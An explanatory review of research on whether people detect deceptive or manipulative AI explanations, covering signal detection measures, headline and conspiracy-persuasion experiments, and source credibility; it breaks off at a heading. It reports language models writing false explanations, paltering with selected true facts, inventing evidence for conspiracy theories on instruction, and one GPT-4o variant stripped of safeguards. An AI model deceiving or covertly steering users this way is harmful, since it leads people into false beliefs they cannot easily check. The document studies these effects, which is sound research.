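# Whether people can detect manipulative or deceptive AI explanations

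## What there is to detect, and how detection is measured

An AI explanation is the reasons an AI system gives for a claim, a verdict or a piece of advice. Most such systems are now large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they can produce reasons for a false claim as easily as for a true one. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied whether readers notice when the claim is false, but they do not always define noticing in the same way.

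In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed people true and invented news headlines, each followed by feedback from an AI system. One invented headline said that Anthony Fauci, the American immunologist, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, labelled the headline true and explained that Fauci, who directs the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had received an honour for research into the causes and treatments of HIV and for encouraging international collaboration. Fauci never won the Nobel Peace Prize, but he did run that institute for decades and receive medals for his work on HIV.

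### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in its wide sense, is any communication that changes someone's belief or choice, including good reasons openly given. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments from Google DeepMind, uses this sense and divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion has an open goal and works through relevant facts and sound reasons, which the other person is free to weigh and reject. Manipulation works by hiding its aim or by bypassing a person's judgement instead of informing it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) instead limits "persuasion" to giving reasons that people can inspect, and treats manipulation as a separate category.

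On either usage, a change of mind is not by itself evidence of manipulation or deception. Someone who reverses their view of a tax proposal because a chatbot explained its contents may simply be better informed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) sought to use deliberative polls as a benchmark for this kind of change. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups. For the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models, most about policy proposals and a control group about travel. The resulting opinion changes tended to run in the same direction as those from the polls. This is mildly reassuring about those models, although, as the researchers point out, two processes can move opinion the same way by different means.

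Deception is deliberately causing a false belief, and lying is only one way to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. Philosophers call a truthful statement made in order to deceive a palter. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her reply is true, but it suggests she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went on a date with him last night.

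Both definitions depend on what the speaker believes and intends, which makes them awkward to apply to a language model. Danry and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining deceptive explanations by their content, as inaccurate accounts of why a true statement is false or a false one true. Under this definition, an explanation that argues for a false conclusion is deceptive even if its individual statements are true and nobody meant harm. A model can therefore produce a deceptive explanation by mistake. Manipulation, however, can push a person towards a correct conclusion.

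### Must manipulation be hidden, and must it be false?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is at its core hidden influence. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, quotes them as saying that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only when the target is unaware of what is going on. If they are right, manipulation that the target detects is only an attempt, and the target cannot notice a successful manipulation while it is working.

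Klenk rejects the view, mainly because some manipulation is open. In one case, a father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. In another case, which Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a worker tempts a rival for promotion, a recovering alcoholic, by drinking in front of her and praising drink, and makes no secret of why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) adds nagging and peer pressure, which are also hard to miss.

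Defenders of the hidden-influence view can weaken their claim and say that only the intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone has no hidden intention. The view's advantage is that it clearly separates manipulation from coercion and ordinary persuasion, which both work in the open. Klenk concedes this advantage but proposes a different distinction, on which manipulation is careless influence. Cohen's *Manipulation and Deception* (2018) also counts unconcealed emotional pressure as manipulation, along with some advertising that deceives nobody. These counterexamples seem decisive against the claim that manipulation is always hidden. They matter less for AI explanations than for family life, because a user who asks a chatbot for reasons normally assumes that it has no stake in the answer, and an influence that depends on that assumption does need to stay hidden.

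The other dispute is whether someone can manipulate using only true statements. Many philosophers have defined manipulation as presenting bad reasons as good ones, or as influence that bypasses or subverts reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes cases that don't fit these definitions easily. In one, a doctor who wants a patient to refuse an expensive treatment says that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90% do, and the patient refuses. The statement is true, but it exploits a known bias in how people respond to figures. Gorin's harder case doesn't rely on a bias. A man stands to inherit from a cousin whose will to live rests on belief in God, so he presents the cousin with the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence. The cousin considers them calmly, is convinced, and dies as the man intended. On Gorin's account,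 the man has manipulated his cousin using only good reasons.

One can reject that last verdict and say the man is wicked but not manipulative. The doctor's case is harder to dismiss, and closer to what a language model might do. Even people who think accurate information is generally not manipulative accept that selecting which information to give can be. One condition in the DeepMind experiments had this form, with the model given a covert goal but told not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A reader who checked every sentence of such a conversation might find nothing wrong with any of them.

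### Four things a reader might notice

"Detecting" a misleading explanation can therefore mean noticing at least four things: that the claim is false, that the reasoning fails to support it, that the speaker is steering (pushing towards a conclusion someone else fixed in advance), or that one's own belief has changed. The Fauci explanation shows how much these can differ.

- **The claim is false.** Someone who remembers who won the Peace Prize in recent years can dismiss the headline without reading the explanation at all. That reader has learned nothing about the quality of the argument or the aims behind it.
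- **The reasoning fails.** A reader with no idea who won can still see that an honour for HIV research need not be a Nobel Prize. Danry and colleagues classed the explanation as logically invalid, meaning that its truth would not guarantee the truth of the verdict. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Their honest explanation for the same headline was that it was false because Barack Obama won the prize in 2009, and they classed that as invalid too. Obama's award rules out nothing about other years.
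- **The speaker is steering.** The researchers obtained the explanation by giving GPT-3 the opening words "This is TRUE because" and having it complete the sentence, so the verdict came first and the reasons followed. A suspicious reader might sense this without knowing whether Fauci had won. Yet the honest explanations came from the same procedure, with the correct verdict filled in. Spotting that a speaker has settled on a conclusion beforehand does not tell the reader whether the conclusion is wrong.
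- **One's own belief has moved.** Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after the feedback. Imagine a reader who goes from 1.2 to 2.1. They still think the headline is probably false, and would say, correctly, that they had not fallen for it. They have nonetheless moved almost a point towards a falsehood, and may not know it. Another reader may notice the movement and put it down to having learned something.

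Most experiments on AI influence measure belief shift, the difference between a person's ratings before and after a message. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, collected ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. This measures how much people's beliefs changed, but not whether they were aware of the change or knew why it happened.

Each of the four also needs its own standard for correct answers. For falsity, someone has to check the facts, and for reasoning, someone has to analyze the argument. Danry and colleagues did both by hand. Steering is easier in one respect, because the experimenter wrote the model's instructions and knows what goal it had. But the instructions do not establish whether manipulation occurred in a given conversation, so Akbulut and colleagues separately counted manipulative cues in the models' messages. For belief shift, the standard is the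 person's own rating, provided the researcher recorded it before the message appeared.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for suspicion

If a reader flags 60 out of 100 manipulative explanations, we can't tell from that alone whether they are good at detecting manipulation, because a reader who flagged every explanation would score 100. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, addresses this by separately measuring how well people tell two kinds of thing apart and how readily they say "yes". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that it suits any area of psychology in which people must discriminate between two types of stimuli.

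McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* uses the standard example of a radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan. If there is a tumour, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If there is none, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. For AI explanations, a manipulative explanation corresponds to a scan with a tumour, and flagging an explanation corresponds to saying "yes". The hit rate H is the share of manipulative explanations that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of honest ones flagged.

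The theory assumes that each explanation leaves the reader with some amount of suspicion. For honest explanations, these amounts form a bell curve, since some honest explanations sound suspicious too. For manipulative explanations, they form a bell curve of the same width, centred higher if the reader has any ability to detect manipulation. The curves overlap, and the reader sets a threshold and flags every explanation above it.

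Two numbers describe this picture. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. To get both from the observed rates, let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Put the centre of the honest curve at 0 and the threshold at k. The share of honest explanations above the threshold is F, which makes z(F) = −k. The manipulative curve has its centre at d', which makes z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other gives

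d' = z(H) − z(F),

and taking minus half their sum gives k − d'/2, the distance from the midpoint to the threshold:

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

The statistic d' measures discernment, the reader's ability to tell manipulative messages from honest ones. A d' of 0 means the reader cannot tell them apart. The statistic c measures response bias, the reader's general readiness to call messages manipulative, whether or not they are. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that a positive c is conservative, meaning the reader needs a good deal of evidence before flagging a message. A negative c means the reader flags messages readily.

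If the reader with 60 hits out of 100 also flags 20 of 100 honest explanations, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d' is about 1.10 and c about 0.29. The same reader then judges another 200 explanations after being warned that AI systems may try to manipulate them.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative explanations flagged | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Honest explanations flagged | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
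| Correct judgements in all | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Criterion, c | 0.29 | −0.14 |

In this invented example, the warning makes the reader more suspicious of all explanations but no better at telling manipulative ones from honest ones. The reader catches 15 more manipulative explanations but also wrongly accuses 15 more honest ones. A study that looked only at the manipulative explanations would report a success, because detection rose from 60% to 75%. Experiments are needed to find out whether real warnings have this effect.

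Real training can produce the opposite pattern. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a course in recognising AI-generated images. The training material contained 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so the analysts might have just learned to answer "AI" more often. In a signal detection analysis, sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved by only 0.12 towards saying "AI", a shift that chance could easily explain. Most of the gain therefore came from better discrimination between real and AI-generated images, although it may be easier to teach people to spot flaws in pictures than flaws in arguments.

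The measures have some practical weaknesses. Participants often judge only a handful of messages, and someone who flags all of them or none has a rate of 1 or 0, for which z is infinite. To avoid this, researchers commonly add half a case to each count before calculating the rates. The measures also assume that both curves have the same width. If the widths differ, d' can appear to change when only the threshold has moved. Other measures do not assume bell curves, and *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies one set of them to the explanations that accompany automated recommendations.

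### When manipulation is rare

Half of the 200 explanations in the worked example were manipulative. Outside the laboratory the share may be far lower, which would make each flag less likely to be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the explanations a person reads are manipulative. Out of 10,000 explanations, 200 are then manipulative and 9,800 are honest. At the rates from before the warning, the reader flags 60% of the manipulative explanations (120) and 20% of the honest ones (1,960). About 6% of these 2,080 flags are correct, compared with 75% in the half-and-half test.

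The warning slightly lowers the share of flags that are correct, to about 4%, because the reader now flags 150 manipulative explanations and 3,430 honest ones. For half of the flags to be correct while the reader still catches as many manipulative explanations as before the warning, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.2%. That would require a d' of about 2.5, more than twice the reader's d'.

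*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for checking AI-assisted work for errors, and the rule applies directly here. The best threshold for flagging an item depends on how common bad items are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad and 2% of explanations are manipulative, the reader should flag an explanation only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a manipulative explanation as from an honest one (98 divided by 2). With a d' of 1.10, evidence that strong is so rare that the reader would catch only roughly one manipulative explanation in 750.

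The two kinds of mistake are seldom equally bad. The reader's original threshold is right if missing a manipulative explanation is about 35 times as bad as flagging an honest one, and the threshold after the warning is right if it is about 57 times as bad. Such ratios are quite plausible for advice on a mortgage or a course of medication, especially if a flag leads only to a second look, but not for a trivia question. So a shift towards suspicion that doesn't improve discernment can still be right, but only if the stakes are high enough.

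### Why a study needs honest explanations

None of these calculations is possible without F. Suppose a study shows people only manipulative explanations, and 60% of participants say they noticed something wrong. If 60% would also have said this about honest explanations, d' is 0 and they detected nothing. If the false-alarm rate is 20%, d' is 1.10, and if it is 5%, d' is 1.90. There is no way to tell from this study which case is true, and more participants would only make the 60% more precise. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) similarly recommends judging misinformation interventions by how well people discern true from false content.

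The honest explanations also have to resemble the deceptive ones in everything except honesty. If the manipulative ones are longer or more emotional, participants can score well by reacting to those differences. Danry and colleagues compared their honest and deceptive explanations on word count, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity and found no significant differences. Each participant saw both kinds. The DeepMind experiments had another purpose, and their comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model. That group is a sensible baseline for belief shift, but it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate for conversations, because the model had a hidden goal in every conversation.

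## Whether false explanations persuade as well as true ones

Readers might have some protection against deceptive explanations even if they never notice one. If true conclusions come with better arguments, and people respond to better arguments, honest explanations should be more persuasive than deceptive ones. People's beliefs should then gradually become more accurate. Language models make this fairly easy to test, because a researcher can have the same model argue either side.

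The headline study that supplied the Fauci example is one such test. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports its final results. The study had 589 Americans rate 20 headlines each. The researchers randomly gave about half of the participants only the AI's verdict ("This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE") and the rest the verdict followed by an explanation.

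### What reasons add to a verdict

An AI can mislead people by labeling a false headline "true" without giving any reasons. The effect of a deceptive explanation is therefore whatever it adds to the effect of a deceptive label. The averages below are people's beliefs after the feedback, on the study's five-point scale, calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients.

| | Honest label | Honest label and explanation | Deceptive label | Deceptive label and explanation |
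|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect on belief came from the label rather than the explanation. Compared with an honest label, a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by about a point. Adding a deceptive explanation increased each shift by another quarter of a point, enough that people who saw these explanations rated false headlines higher, on average, than true ones.

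Danry and colleagues give the added effect as 0.32 on false headlines and −0.72 on true ones. Both numbers are interaction terms, meaning differences between differences. On false headlines, adding an explanation changes belief by 0.25 when the label is deceptive and by −0.07 when it is honest, a difference of 0.32. On true headlines the corresponding difference is −0.40, and subtracting 0.32 from that gives −0.72. Both terms are statistically significant, so the explanations did matter, but reading −0.72 as the extra fall in belief overstates that fall almost threefold.

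Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements, and the explanations had no detectable added effect. Deceptive labels alone raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and the interaction term for explanations was 0.01. Perhaps people have so little to go on with trivia that they defer to the label. In their preprint, Danry and colleagues also list "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and give as their example of a deceptive explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange. This may only be a mistake in the illustration, but it raises some doubt about the trivia materials.

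### Flawed logic and individual differences

Deceptive explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less effective when they were logically invalid (p = 0.02), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed when the verdict didn't follow from the reasons, and that teaching people to spot this might help.

The effect is smaller than it sounds, because −0.35 is another interaction term. The coefficients put average belief in false headlines at 2.58 for valid deceptive explanations and 2.35 for invalid ones, compared with 1.66 for valid honest explanations and 1.78 for invalid ones. Measured against honest explanations, invalid deceptive explanations therefore kept more than half the effect of valid ones, which fits older findings that people often accept a reason without examining it closely. These figures are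 uncertain, because the researchers describe the analysis as covering only ratings made with an explanation, but their regression table lists all 11,780 ratings, including those from people who saw only labels.

Danry and colleagues also gave participants three puzzles from the cognitive reflection test, in which the obvious answer is wrong, to see what kind of person resists deceptive feedback. People who do well on such puzzles are usually better at telling fake news from real news. In this study, however, their scores made no significant difference to how far deceptive feedback moved them, with or without explanations. Three puzzles are a coarse measure, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

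Deceptive labels raised belief in false headlines more among participants who trusted AI more, by roughly an extra third of a point for each standard deviation of trust. Explanations did not change this. But participants answered the trust questions at the end, after 20 rounds of feedback, so some may have trusted the AI because it had persuaded them.

The researchers conclude that people who consider themselves well informed may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines (0.18, p = 0.02). Their coefficients support a weaker claim, that the explanations removed most of the small protection associated with self-rated knowledge but did not reverse it. Each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge went with 0.16 points less belief in a false headline when participants saw only deceptive labels, and 0.05 points less when they saw deceptive explanations. Participants rated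 their knowledge after reading the feedback, so a deceptive explanation could itself have made them feel better informed.

### Do deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones?

The paper's full title says that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs "more often" than honest ones, but the supporting analysis measures how far beliefs moved. For each rating made with an explanation, Danry and colleagues calculated the size of the change in belief, ignoring its direction. On false headlines, the average change was 0.39 points after honest explanations and 0.68 after deceptive ones. On true headlines, it was 0.54 and 0.94. They had not preregistered this comparison, meaning they had not publicly committed to it before seeing the data.

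The larger problem is that honest feedback often tells people what they already suspect, which leaves it less room than deceptive feedback to change their ratings. A reader who already rates a false headline at 1.2 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move only 0.2 points towards an honest verdict but 3.8 points towards a deceptive one.

A rough correction is possible if we assume that nearly all of the movement was toward the AI's position. We can then use the final averages to estimate where people started, and calculate what share of the possible movement each kind of explanation produced.

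| | Implied rating before | Rating after | Change | Share of available distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest explanation | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 39% |
| False headline, deceptive explanation | 1.96 | 2.64 | 0.68 | 22% |
| True headline, honest explanation | 3.23 | 3.77 | 0.54 | 31% |
| True headline, deceptive explanation | 3.30 | 2.36 | 0.94 | 41% |

The implied starting points for each type of headline nearly match, as they should if the assumption is about right. On this measure, honest explanations did better on false headlines and deceptive ones did better on true headlines. Share of available distance isn't obviously the right measure either, but the ranking should not depend so heavily on which measure is used. The experiment shows that deceptive explanations persuade people quite readily, but not that they persuade better than honest ones.

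The experiment was also not well suited to finding an advantage for truth. GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines, and the researchers kept the most relevant and least repetitive. They then discarded explanations at random until valid and invalid ones were about equally common among both the honest and the deceptive explanations, which left 28 headlines. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of deception, but if true conclusions normally have better arguments behind them, the balancing removed that advantage.

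### What later models show

GPT-3's explanations were only a sentence or two long, but later models can hold a conversation and answer objections. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much more persuasive this makes an AI assistant than just stating an answer. In one experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions, and the assistant then disputed a correct answer that each student was very confident in (95% on average). The share of students who adopted the wrong answer was 17% when the assistant only sent a message saying it was correct, and 42% when the assistant could argue for it in a chat.

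It is harder to tell from this kind of experiment whether true arguments persuade better than false ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two possible answers per question while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tried to persuade them to choose either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, whom the researchers paid for success, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

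These rates can overstate the advantage of truthful persuasion because they include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. If people answering alone got 70% right, for example, most of the apparent advantage would disappear, because truthful persuasion would have added about 19 points to the share choosing the right answer and deceptive persuasion would have added about 16 points to the share choosing the wrong one.

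Jones and colleagues avoid this difficulty by counting only cases in which the assistant disagreed with the student's first answer. In their first experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the assistant won over 76% of students when arguing for the truth and 82% when arguing for a falsehood on the last question, which the student had been unsure about. Chance could explain this difference. On the first question they discussed, which the student had been confident about, the assistant succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones in two experiments combined.

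The assistant was more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones, but only among confident students. This difference may have more to do with the students than with the arguments. Confident students who heard an argument for a false answer had been right and probably knew something that supported their answer, while those who heard an argument for a true answer had been wrong and may have had only a mistaken hunch to defend.

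### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran a larger test on beliefs that people care about more than quiz answers. Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the 11 September 2001 attacks were an inside job, and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Unlike in the headline study, this gave arguments for and against the theory similar room to change people's ratings.

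An AI then argued for or against the theory, chosen at random, in a conversation that usually lasted five to ten minutes. The researchers call arguing for a theory "bunking", by analogy with debunking. In three of the four experiments, their instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed by further training, and the second used the ordinary version. The fourth used four of the most advanced models at the time.

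| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

GPT-4o's effect on people's beliefs did not differ significantly between arguing for conspiracy theories and arguing against them in either experiment. Removing its safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary model was just as willing to promote conspiracy theories. Newer models produced larger shifts, and some were more persuasive when arguing for the theories while others were more persuasive when arguing against them. Making more false claims did not clearly make a model more persuasive. An automated fact-checker judged 41% of the supporting claims false in Claude's conversations promoting conspiracy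 theories, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini, yet Claude shifted beliefs at least as much.

In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, and gave the two almost identical ratings for bias. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. The second experiment gave similar results. One pooled analysis of all four experiments reports higher ratings for the debunking AI instead, but this conflicts with the researchers' discussion of their findings and may be a mistake.

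Mild flattery may partly explain this. The participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the bunking AI agreed with their suspicions while the debunking AI contradicted them. Whatever the reason, a user who relied on how good the arguments seemed would have leaned slightly towards the wrong AI.

Participants who had reported more trust in AI moved further both towards the truth and away from it, while frequent users of AI moved less. Costello and colleagues asked about trust before the conversation, so their result doesn't have the headline study's timing problem. With less trust, participants would have been harder to mislead but would also have benefited less from debunking.

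In the first and fourth experiments, debunking produced large changes in belief more often than bunking, which more often produced small ones. The averages do not show this difference. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, about twice the share for bunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that bunking persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking persuaded fewer people to give one up almost entirely. Truth may therefore have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But some of the difference could come from where participants started on the scale. A 40-point fall is possible only from 40 or above, and a 40-point rise only from 60 or below. The debunking group in the first experiment started at 55 on average, which leaves more room for large falls than for large rises.

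### Correction, accuracy and refusal

For ethical reasons, everyone who had talked to a bunking AI then read that it might have used false information. They also talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. With this correction, belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to about 6 points below its starting level, and by 14.6 points in the second, to about 3 below. In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to a debunking AI also had a corrective conversation, but the effect of the debunking persisted, so people were evidently not just reversing whatever they had last heard.

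This is good evidence that the new beliefs could still be corrected, but weaker evidence about whether people would recover by themselves. The correction came within minutes, after an explicit warning of deception, from a system that had the misleading AI's exact statements and instructions. A user misled at home has none of this, and no particular reason to look for it.

Costello and colleagues had more success changing the AI's instructions. In the third experiment, with 818 participants, they told ordinary GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked as well as before, but bunking became much weaker. In about 15% of bunking conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory,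 its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction.

That remaining effect is a reason for caution. Most claims in the bunking conversations were accurate in all three GPT-4o experiments, and even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief, by about 11 points in the first two experiments and 5 in the third. The model was paltering, meaning it picked suggestive facts and left out the context that would have made them harmless.

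In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had received the accuracy instruction, although it had not. It tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. It refused outright in 16% and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Among people assigned to hear it argue for the theory, belief fell by an average of 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instruction to promote the theory between 88% and 97% of the time, so this protection depends on which company's model a person uses.

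### Whether truth has a built-in advantage

The hope that truth will win out depends on there being more and better support for true conclusions than for false ones, and on people being able to tell good support from bad.

The accuracy experiment partly supports the first claim. When GPT-4o had to stick to the facts, it was less persuasive arguing for conspiracy theories than against them, although the gap was only about 3 points in the conversations where it tried to persuade. When it could make up evidence, the gap disappeared. True claims therefore seem to have an advantage in evidence only when the speaker is unwilling or unable to lie, which by definition excludes deceptive speakers.

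The claim about audiences has less support. Participants could not check the claims during a conversation, and they rated invented evidence at least as highly as real evidence. In the headline study, participants were somewhat sensitive to bad logic, but invalid arguments for false headlines still persuaded them.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Bunking by Claude or Grok raised it by less than 9 points, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance, even though these models had moved private belief about equally in both directions. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake, which would slow the spread of a false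 belief without protecting the person who holds it.

Conspiracy theories have limits as a test case. Some are not clearly false (one of the topics was the possible laboratory origin of COVID-19), and Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who had not made up their minds. Firm believers and firm sceptics might respond differently, as the confident students did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But those students resisted false arguments on questions they could already answer confidently and correctly, and Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult language models about things they do not already know.

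## Judging the source of an explanation

People who cannot judge a claim can still judge its source. A patient who knows no pharmacology may reasonably believe a pharmacist and doubt an advertisement. The patient is assessing what psychologists call source credibility, which a social psychology textbook from Macmillan divides into expertise and trustworthiness. A credible source needs both. A tobacco company's chemist may know a great deal about nicotine but have a motive to mislead, and an honest friend may know nothing about it.

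### The same article from a different author

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured how much the source matters by attributing the same articles to different sources. Students in a Yale history course first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how much they trusted a long list of writers and publications. Five days later, a guest lecturer asked them to read four short articles on current issues. Each article came in versions for and against, with the same number of facts, and ended with the name of its supposed source. For example, some students read an article on atomic submarines attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

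The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions. In the table, the figure after each source is the share of students who had rated it trustworthy. "Change" is the percentage of readers who moved towards the article's position minus the percentage who moved away.

| Topic | Trusted source | Change | Distrusted source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | Medical journal (94.7%) | 22.6% | Picture magazine (5.9%) | 13.3% |
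| Building an atomic submarine | Oppenheimer (93.7%) | 36.0% | *Pravda* (1.3%) | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | Government planning bulletin (80.9%) | 22.9% | Right-wing columnist (17.0%) | −3.8% |
| The future of cinemas | *Fortune* magazine (89.2%) | 12.9% | Film gossip columnist (21.2%) | 16.7% |
| All topics | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The gossip columnist's small lead over *Fortune* was a difference of one reader, since each group had about 30. Across the four topics, the trusted sources did more than three times as well as the untrusted ones.

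Students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones. They answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after a distrusted one, a difference that chance could explain. Those who read the *Pravda* article understood it but did not accept its conclusion.

The name also changed what students thought of the argument. Among students who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought its facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted, and 51.2% when it was not. Among students who didn't already agree, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. People's view of a source evidently affects their view of its argument, so people who misjudge the source can also misjudge the reasoning.

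### When the message outlasts its source

Four weeks later, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, arguments from the less credible sources were as likely to have changed people's minds as arguments from the trusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that students had stopped connecting what they had read with who had written it. Psychologists call this delayed rise in the influence of a doubtful source the sleeper effect.

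Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect. In 1988, after 17 experiments, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues concluded that it appears reliably when people note the important arguments in a message, learn a reason to doubt it only afterwards, and then immediately rate how trustworthy the source is. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis, found a broadly similar pattern. Persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong impression at first. It grew more when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message.

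An AI explanation is more likely to produce a sleeper effect if people learn about its source afterwards. Someone who knows from the start that they are talking to a chatbot is unlikely to show the effect. Someone who reads a chatbot's case for a particular mattress, and learns the next day that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation, is more likely to. They may discount the advice at once but still favour that mattress a month later. Information about the source can also get lost when people pass text on. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a paper on warning labels for fake news, gives the example of a friend who forwards an article without its original label. People also routinely paste chatbot text into emails and documents, where nothing shows its origin.

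But the sleeper effect can only restore influence that a message lost because of its source's poor reputation, so it has nothing to restore if people don't discount a message for coming from an AI.

### Believing by default

Hovland and Weiss's students knew beforehand whom to doubt. Spotting a liar without that help is much harder. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

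If a lie is treated as the signal, a single judge with these rates would have a sensitivity (d') of about 0.20 and a criterion (c) of about 0.18. The judges could barely tell lies from truths and leaned towards believing what they heard.

*Truth-Default Theory* (2014), by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, starts from that leaning. In Levine's account, people normally believe what others tell them and don't consider that it might be a lie unless something triggers suspicion. Triggers include an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, and a warning from a third party.

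Believing people by default is sensible where lies are rare. If 2% of statements are lies, a person who believes everything is right 98% of the time, while a judge with Bond and DePaulo's rates would be right only about 61% of the time, mostly because they would mistake truths for lies. But people who believe by default miss most lies when they hear them. In *How People Really Detect Lies*, Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students about a lie they had uncovered in their own lives. The students had mostly relied on information from other people or on physical evidence, often long after the lie was told.

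### Vigilance and what it runs on

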